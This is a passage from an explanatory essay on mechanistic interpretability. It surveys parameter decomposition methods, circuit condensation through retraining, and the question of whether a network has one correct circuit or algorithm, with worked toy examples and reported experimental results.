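- Minimality: for any input, a few components must be enough to reproduce the network's output. The method estimates from gradients which components matter most, runs the network with only those, and penalises the difference in output.
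- Simplicity: the components in use should have low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so a rank-one matrix takes a single weighted sum of its inputs and writes it along one fixed direction.

Braun and colleagues derive the last two terms from description length. Each component used on an input costs

log₂ C + α × rank

bits, where log₂ C identifies the component and α is the number of bits per rank. Suppose there are about 1,000 components and α is 8. Two rank-one components then cost 18 bits each, or 36 if the network needs both. Merging them gives a rank-two component that costs 26 bits. On inputs that need only one of them, though, the merged component still costs 26 bits instead of 18. Merging therefore saves bits if the two occur together in more than about 44% of the cases where either is needed. A larger α leads to smaller components,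 so somebody has to choose how finely to divide the network.

A decomposition can include fake components that cancel each other out. For example, a weight of 3 can be written as 3 + 5 − 5. Removing both 5 and −5 doesn't change the output, so they look like real components that this input doesn't need, but removing only one of them does change it. Braun and colleagues therefore define a component as inactive only if it can be removed partly or completely, alone or with other inactive components, without affecting the output. Checking every combination would take too long, so their method relies on gradient estimates.

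They tried the method on small networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. One stores 40 features in 10 dimensions, using superposition. The method found a component for each feature, and the components' directions were nearly perfect, but their weights were about 6% too small. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could have found at most 10 components. Another network has 50 neurons but computes 100 functions, each spread over several neurons. The method found a component for every function, although some components also carried part of a second function. When the same computation was spread over two layers, the components spanned both layers but had more imperfections.

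Each component uses as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on settings such as the number of components allowed per input. The method was therefore practical only for toy networks.

### Two successors to the method

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which take far less memory. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a small extra network that assigns each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. Each piece is then multiplied by a random number between g and 1, so it keeps its full strength at g = 1 and may shrink by any amount at g = 0. The output must stay the same. A penalty pushes the importances down, so a piece keeps a high g only if weakening it would change the output.

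On the network with 40 features, the average size of the recovered weights was within about 1% of the original. On the network that computes 100 functions, the old and new methods both found 100 components in the weights leading into the neurons, but they disagreed about the weights leading out. There, the old method found roughly one component per function, whereas the new one found a single component of rank 50 that every input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think the original result was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. If they are right, the old decomposition seemed to meet all three requirements even though it divided one of this toy network's two matrices incorrectly.

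Low rank is also not enough to separate different operations. The two rows of weights in the plain pixel network, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are multiples of each other, so the whole layer has rank one. A single piece could hold the weights of both h₁ and h₂, even though the network uses them on different inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, saw signs of this in pieces that did one job for strongly positive inputs and an unrelated job for strongly negative ones. Their method adds a penalty that favours pieces needed on fewer inputs. It also tests the decomposition by weakening the supposedly unimportant pieces, both at random and in the most damaging way it can find.

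They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, but did not decompose the weights that convert tokens into activations and back. The decomposition uses 9,972 pieces, of which an average of 205 (about 2%) matter at each position in a text. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so all the pieces together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million weights in the matrices they replace. Most of the compression is therefore in what one has to examine for a single input, not in the description of the whole network.

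Bushnaq and colleagues measure the loss by how well the decomposed model predicts text. They also convert this into the share of the original model's training that would have produced an equally good model:

| Pieces used | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
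| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 brings performance down to that of a model that had received only 12% of the training. What the model learned in the remaining 88% therefore seems hard to capture with the pieces marked as important.

Deliberate damage is worse. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ways to weaken the unimportant pieces, the divergence between the two models' predictions (zero if they are identical) was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the decomposition no longer worked. As with the short proofs, errors that are tolerable in typical cases become large in the worst case. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, so it is unclear how much of this counts as a failure.

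They also compared their weight pieces with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. When each method was trained in its usual way, the weight pieces gave better predictions for the same number of active parts. They no longer had a clear advantage when both methods were trained on matching objectives, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained on.

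### Retraining the network to have a smaller circuit

Changing the network can also shorten the explanation. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrains language models so that a chosen behaviour depends on fewer connections. One such behaviour is completing "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The explanation's length is the number of connections, or edges, in the circuit. The method limits the loss by allowing accuracy on the task to fall by at most 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, to rise by at most 5%.

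The method repeats the following steps:

1. Estimate how much each remaining edge matters and disable the weakest 30%. A disabled edge carries the activation from a similar prompt with a different answer, as in an interchange intervention.
2. Train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, until the reduced model's output is close to the original model's.
3. Keep the change if the model stays within both limits on new data. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

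Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best method without retraining in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. In one exception, a small Qwen model completing descriptions of Python code, the circuit had 1,877 edges with retraining and 798 without. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without retraining, the circuits were larger in 29 of 32 cases, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights.

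A computer can test every subset of a small circuit's edges, which is impossible for a large circuit. A circuit with 13 edges has only 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar ran this test on 19 circuits and found that 11 had no smaller subset that still worked. The other eight contained edges that the step-by-step search had failed to remove.

But the circuit belongs to the retrained model, and retraining can change the internal steps, which is why Hamblin and colleagues avoided retraining. There is some evidence that the retrained model still works much like the original. For the behaviour with Mary and John, 17 of the condensed circuit's 24 attention heads have roles that earlier researchers had documented in the original. Senthil Kumar describes the circuit as a sufficient part of the known mechanism, not a reconstruction of the whole. It also predicted the original model's mistakes better than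 an ordinary circuit of the same size in 10 of 11 comparisons.

The number of edges also leaves out part of the description. An edge may lead to a feed-forward module with millions of weights, and the count doesn't include whatever that module computes. It also leaves out the adapter's weights, although training the adapter may have moved part of the computation into them.

### Activations and what the network does with them

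A proof of 2²¹ operations, a message of 1,405 bits and a circuit of 13 edges have no common scale, and the losses differ as much as the lengths. We can see what this means by changing one weight in the plain pixel network:

y = h₁ + h₂ becomes y = h₁ − h₂

The original network computes |x₁ − x₂|, while the changed one computes x₁ − x₂. Both networks have the same hidden activations on every input, so a sparse autoencoder trained on them would find the same features, need the same number of bits and have the same reconstruction error. Its score wouldn't show that the networks do different things. A proof about how often the output equals |x₁ − x₂| would reveal the difference, and so would a decomposition that included the output weights. Substituting the rebuilt activations and measuring the error in y would test whether the features keep the information the output needs, but it wouldn't describe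 how the network uses that information.

Braun and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that sparse autoencoders compress a collection of activations, while their own method compresses the process that acts on them. In a small experiment in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a network stores five features in two dimensions and then passes them through a layer that only copies its input. Listing what the activations represent takes all five features, and a larger dictionary could split them further. The method found just two rank-one pieces in the copying layer, one for each dimension, which is the fewest that can add up to the layer.

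## Is there one right algorithm and one right circuit?

More than one explanation of a network can be short and accurate. Researchers usually write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that the field expects a single right explanation. To check whether there is only one, they trained networks small enough for a computer to search through the possible explanations.

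### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of neural networks both circuit-first and algorithm-first. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), so the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the circuits that made no errors. They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A description counts if some dividing line between low and high activations makes the mapping consistent. In the algorithm-first search, they took formulas for XOR and tried to match the intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They kept only matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. An appendix gives the counts for a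 second network of the same size:

| What they counted | Test | Main example | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduce the behaviour | No errors | 85 | 59 |
| Readings per circuit, on average | Consistent mapping | 536 | 1,936 |
| Algorithms that fit the network | Perfect interchange accuracy | 2 of 2 tried | 4 of 56 tried |
| Places where these algorithms fit | Perfect interchange accuracy | 159 | 12 |

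Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median number of explanations was 38 for the circuit-first search and 8 for the algorithm-first search. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

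### How much the explanations really differ

Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. For inputs A and B, two of the four formulas that fit the second network are "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". Both formulas match the same neurons, but one takes a high activation to mean that "A or B" is true, and the other takes it to mean that "neither" is false, which is equivalent. The interchange test can't distinguish these readings, as with the wrongly scaled mapping for the rescaled pixel network. The other two formulas are related in the same way and only add a redundant check to the first two. There are 12 places because some neurons duplicate each other, so either can stand for the same step.

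The circuit-first count includes readings that differ only in states no input can produce. For example, one neuron in the second hidden layer receives the values "not both" and "neither", and it can be read either as firing if at least one value is true or as copying "not both". These readings disagree only if "neither" is true while "not both" is false, which is impossible. Méloux and colleagues also didn't require circuits to be minimal, so a working circuit with a harmless connection added can count as another circuit.

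Other differences are real. That neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when they differ. If we draw the dividing line between the lowest and middle levels, the neuron detects "not both"; if we draw it between the middle and highest levels, the neuron detects "exactly one", which is already the network's answer. Both readings fit the rest of the circuit. A variable with three values would avoid the choice but make the description longer.

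### Matching almost any algorithm to almost any network

Méloux and colleagues used simple mappings that assign a variable to one or a few neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow a mapping to be as complicated as one likes. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with digital pictures or texts.
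- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer lead to that output.
- The network has room for each variable of the algorithm in a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

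Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are realistic and prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. It fails for some networks, such as the plain pixel network, which has the same hidden activations for the inputs (5, 2) and (6, 3).

The proof works through the network layer by layer. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute any of the algorithm's variables from them. The mapping puts the variable's value in one coordinate and keeps the remaining information in the spare coordinate, so later layers can still use it.

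Swaps are harder, because they combine coordinates from different inputs. The mapping must turn each combination back into activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. Such activations always exist, so we can define the mapping to produce them. Suppose the algorithm's answer for a swap in the three-unit pixel network is 7. The mapping can set the hidden units to (0, 7, 0). The output is then −0 + 7 + 2 × 0 = 7, so the network passes the test, but only because we built the answer into the mapping.

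### Finding such mappings in practice

Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, using networks whose every step can be undone. Their first task was to judge whether two pairs are alike. With linear mappings, they found the variable "the first two are equal" in the early layers of a network trained on this task, but the results were much worse in the third layer. The more complex mappings were nearly perfect in every layer. Where the variable appeared to be therefore depended on the kind of mapping. Even a network with random weights scored above 80% with the most complex mapping.

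The next experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, and the task of completing a sentence about John giving something to Mary. The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. Complex mappings reached 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model succeeds at the task.

For the pairs task, an algorithm that starts by copying the first input stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect their mapping networks were too small. This was the only algorithm whose mappings were hard to find, though Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter's team found the required mappings strikingly difficult to identify. Contrived mappings are often easy to train, so we can't assume they will be hard to find.

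### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that a contrived mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm, but object that it gives no basis for predicting what the network will do on new inputs. They add that people want to know how further training will change a network and how it will handle a task whose boundaries nobody has fully specified. An explanation that helps with these predictions should be compact.

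One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. Mappings trained on sentences with one set of names did well on new sentences with those names but had low accuracy on sentences with other names, so the usual test on held-out data is too lenient. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict a model's success on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

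### Allowing only linear mappings

Linear mappings suit the way layers take weighted sums, and they also have some experimental support. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's, whereas the most complex mapping was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear mapping measured something the model had learned. But the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

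Sutter and colleagues find this evidence suggestive but know of no principled way to turn it into an argument for linearity. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a test limited to linear mappings will miss it, but allowing every mapping makes the test meaningless. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, though such a variable would be hard to find with linear methods.

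Even if linearity is justified, it doesn't guarantee a single algorithm. The three-unit pixel network has hidden units u₁, u₂ and u₃ and the output −u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃. We can describe it in two ways:

P = u₃, Q = −u₁ + u₂ + u₃, answer = P + Q

M = u₂ + u₃, m = u₁ − u₃, answer = M − m

One algorithm uses P, the amount by which the left pixel is brighter than the right, and Q, the amount by which the right is brighter than the left. The other uses M, the brightness of the brighter pixel, and m, the brightness of the darker one. In both cases, u₁ is the third coordinate. Copying M from a run on (9, 4) into a run on (2, 5) changes the hidden units from (2, 5, 0) to (2, 9, 0). The output is then −2 + 9 = 7, which equals M − m = 9 − 2. Both algorithms give the right answer for every pair of brightnesses and after every swap of their own variables, so we can't choose between them by testing more pictures.

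### Explanations for a purpose

Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that more than one algorithm or circuit can explain the same network. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict what a network will do and help people control it. Physics has a precedent in Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world with different quantities but make the same predictions.

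In the pixel network, which explanation is more useful can depend on the purpose. Someone who wants the network to ignore edges where the left pixel is brighter can hold P at zero, but the explanation using M and m has no single variable for this. M is more convenient for limiting the effect of glare on the brighter pixel.

Control alone is too weak a requirement, since the complex mappings gave perfect control over random language models on the test sentences. A pragmatist therefore also has to require explanations to predict new cases. Explanations that agree on the cases tried so far may disagree on others, and then it matters which one is right.

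### Choosing the shortest total description

The compression view chooses the shortest total description, including the mapping, which works well against the most contrived mappings. If brightness is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 10,000 combinations of base and source, and a mapping that lists the activations for each one may need thousands of entries. Each linear mapping above needs only six coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1, which take about 9.5 bits in total.

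Since the two linear mappings are equally long, the choice depends on the lengths of the algorithms. We can measure an algorithm's length by counting the operations needed to write it out in full, starting from the pixels. The "excess" of one number over another is the difference between them if the first is larger, and zero otherwise.

| Operations the language has words for | P + Q | M − m |
|---|---|---|
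| Plus, minus, ReLU | 5 | 7 |
| Plus, minus, larger of two, smaller of two | 5 | 3 |
| All of these and "excess" | 3 | 3 |

P + Q has the shorter total in the first language, M − m has the shorter total in the second, and the two tie in the third. One could define the missing words in each language, so an explanation's total can't differ between languages by more than the length of those definitions. This difference hardly matters when one explanation is thousands of bits shorter than another, but here it determines which explanation is shorter.

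Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can identify the one right explanation, and ask why a single extra node should rule out an entirely different one. In their experiments, preferring simple or sparse explanations still left more than one. A small difference in length is poor evidence about how a network works, so it would be more informative to report every explanation that is nearly as short as the shortest, along with the language used to measure their length.

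### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

It may be possible to tell whether two networks work the same way without first describing how they work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, P + Q and M − m are not equivalent, because the three-unit network implements both but the plain network implements only P + Q. M can't be computed from the plain network's hidden units, which have the same activations for (5, 2) and (6, 3) even though the brighter pixel is 5 in the first and 6 in the second.

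Exact equivalence is rare, so the researchers measure how far apart the two sets of implementing networks are. They take the network in either set that is farthest from its nearest counterpart in the other set, and use that distance. Since nobody can list all the networks in a set, they estimate equivalence as follows:

1. Take each network's circuit and change components outside it. The resulting variants should have the same interpretation as the original.
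2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time.

The result is a score called congruity, equal to 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is the number of comparisons that favour the network's own variant. Over 10 rounds, congruity is 1 if 10 of the 20 comparisons favour the variant, 0.4 if 16 do, and 0 if all 20 do.

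The researchers first tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers for six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

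They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with Mary and John. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. If the method is reliable, people could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights to learn how one with 2.8 billion performs the task.

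The researchers also prove limits on the distance D between two interpretations. In simplified notation:

(d − s)/(r + 1) ≤ D ≤ d + s + 2ω + κ₁ + κ₂

Here d is the difference between the networks' activations after the best linear transformation, and s allows for differences in the networks' outputs and for activations that don't correspond linearly to the output. r is an upper limit on how much a small change in a circuit can alter the activations, and ω is the error in judging circuits by their activations. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how different two networks can be while still sharing each interpretation.

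Very different activations therefore imply different interpretations if s and r are small. Similar activations imply similar interpretations only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small too. If d is 0.1 but κ₁ and κ₂ are both 2, the upper limit on the difference between the interpretations is above 4, which is too high to show that they are similar. This happens with very abstract interpretations, which fit many different networks.

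The method doesn't require naming the algorithm, but for the language models it needs a circuit to make the variants. If several circuits reproduce the behaviour, the choice of circuit changes which components count as irrelevant, and perhaps the score. The definition also depends on which mappings are allowed. If every mapping is allowed, almost every network implements almost every algorithm, so equivalence means very little.

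### Rules for drawing conclusions

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers have good tools for looking inside networks but no general rules for getting from their observations to claims about mechanisms. They propose a set of principles, based partly on the history of neuroscience:

- What researchers find depends on how they measure it, so the choice of measurement is part of the evidence.
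- Whether to explain a behaviour by neurons, features, circuits or something else is a hypothesis to test.
- A network may represent information without using it.
- Showing that a component affects the behaviour doesn't show what the component does.
- Knowing what each component does doesn't show how the components depend on one another.
- Researchers should look for what stays the same across networks and conditions, and then reconsider their choice of what to study.

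Silencing components separately and then together can reveal whether they depend on each other, as an experiment in mice shows. Before a planned movement, both halves of a region of the motor cortex show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each half can evidently restore the other. The same comparison could also expose duplicate neurons in a neural network, which testing one component at a time may miss.

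These principles specify what kind of evidence a claim needs, but not how much. They also provide no way to choose between P + Q and M − m in the three-unit network, where both algorithms pass every test. The advice to look for what stays the same is more useful here, because it applies to competing explanations as well as to different networks. Hu and colleagues mention that separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different features that cover much the same space. Similarly, all 12 algorithm-first matches in the second XOR network assign the same neuron to "both inputs are 1" or its opposite. The interchange test therefore settles what that neuron stands for among the formulas tried, although the circuit-first search also allowed other readings.
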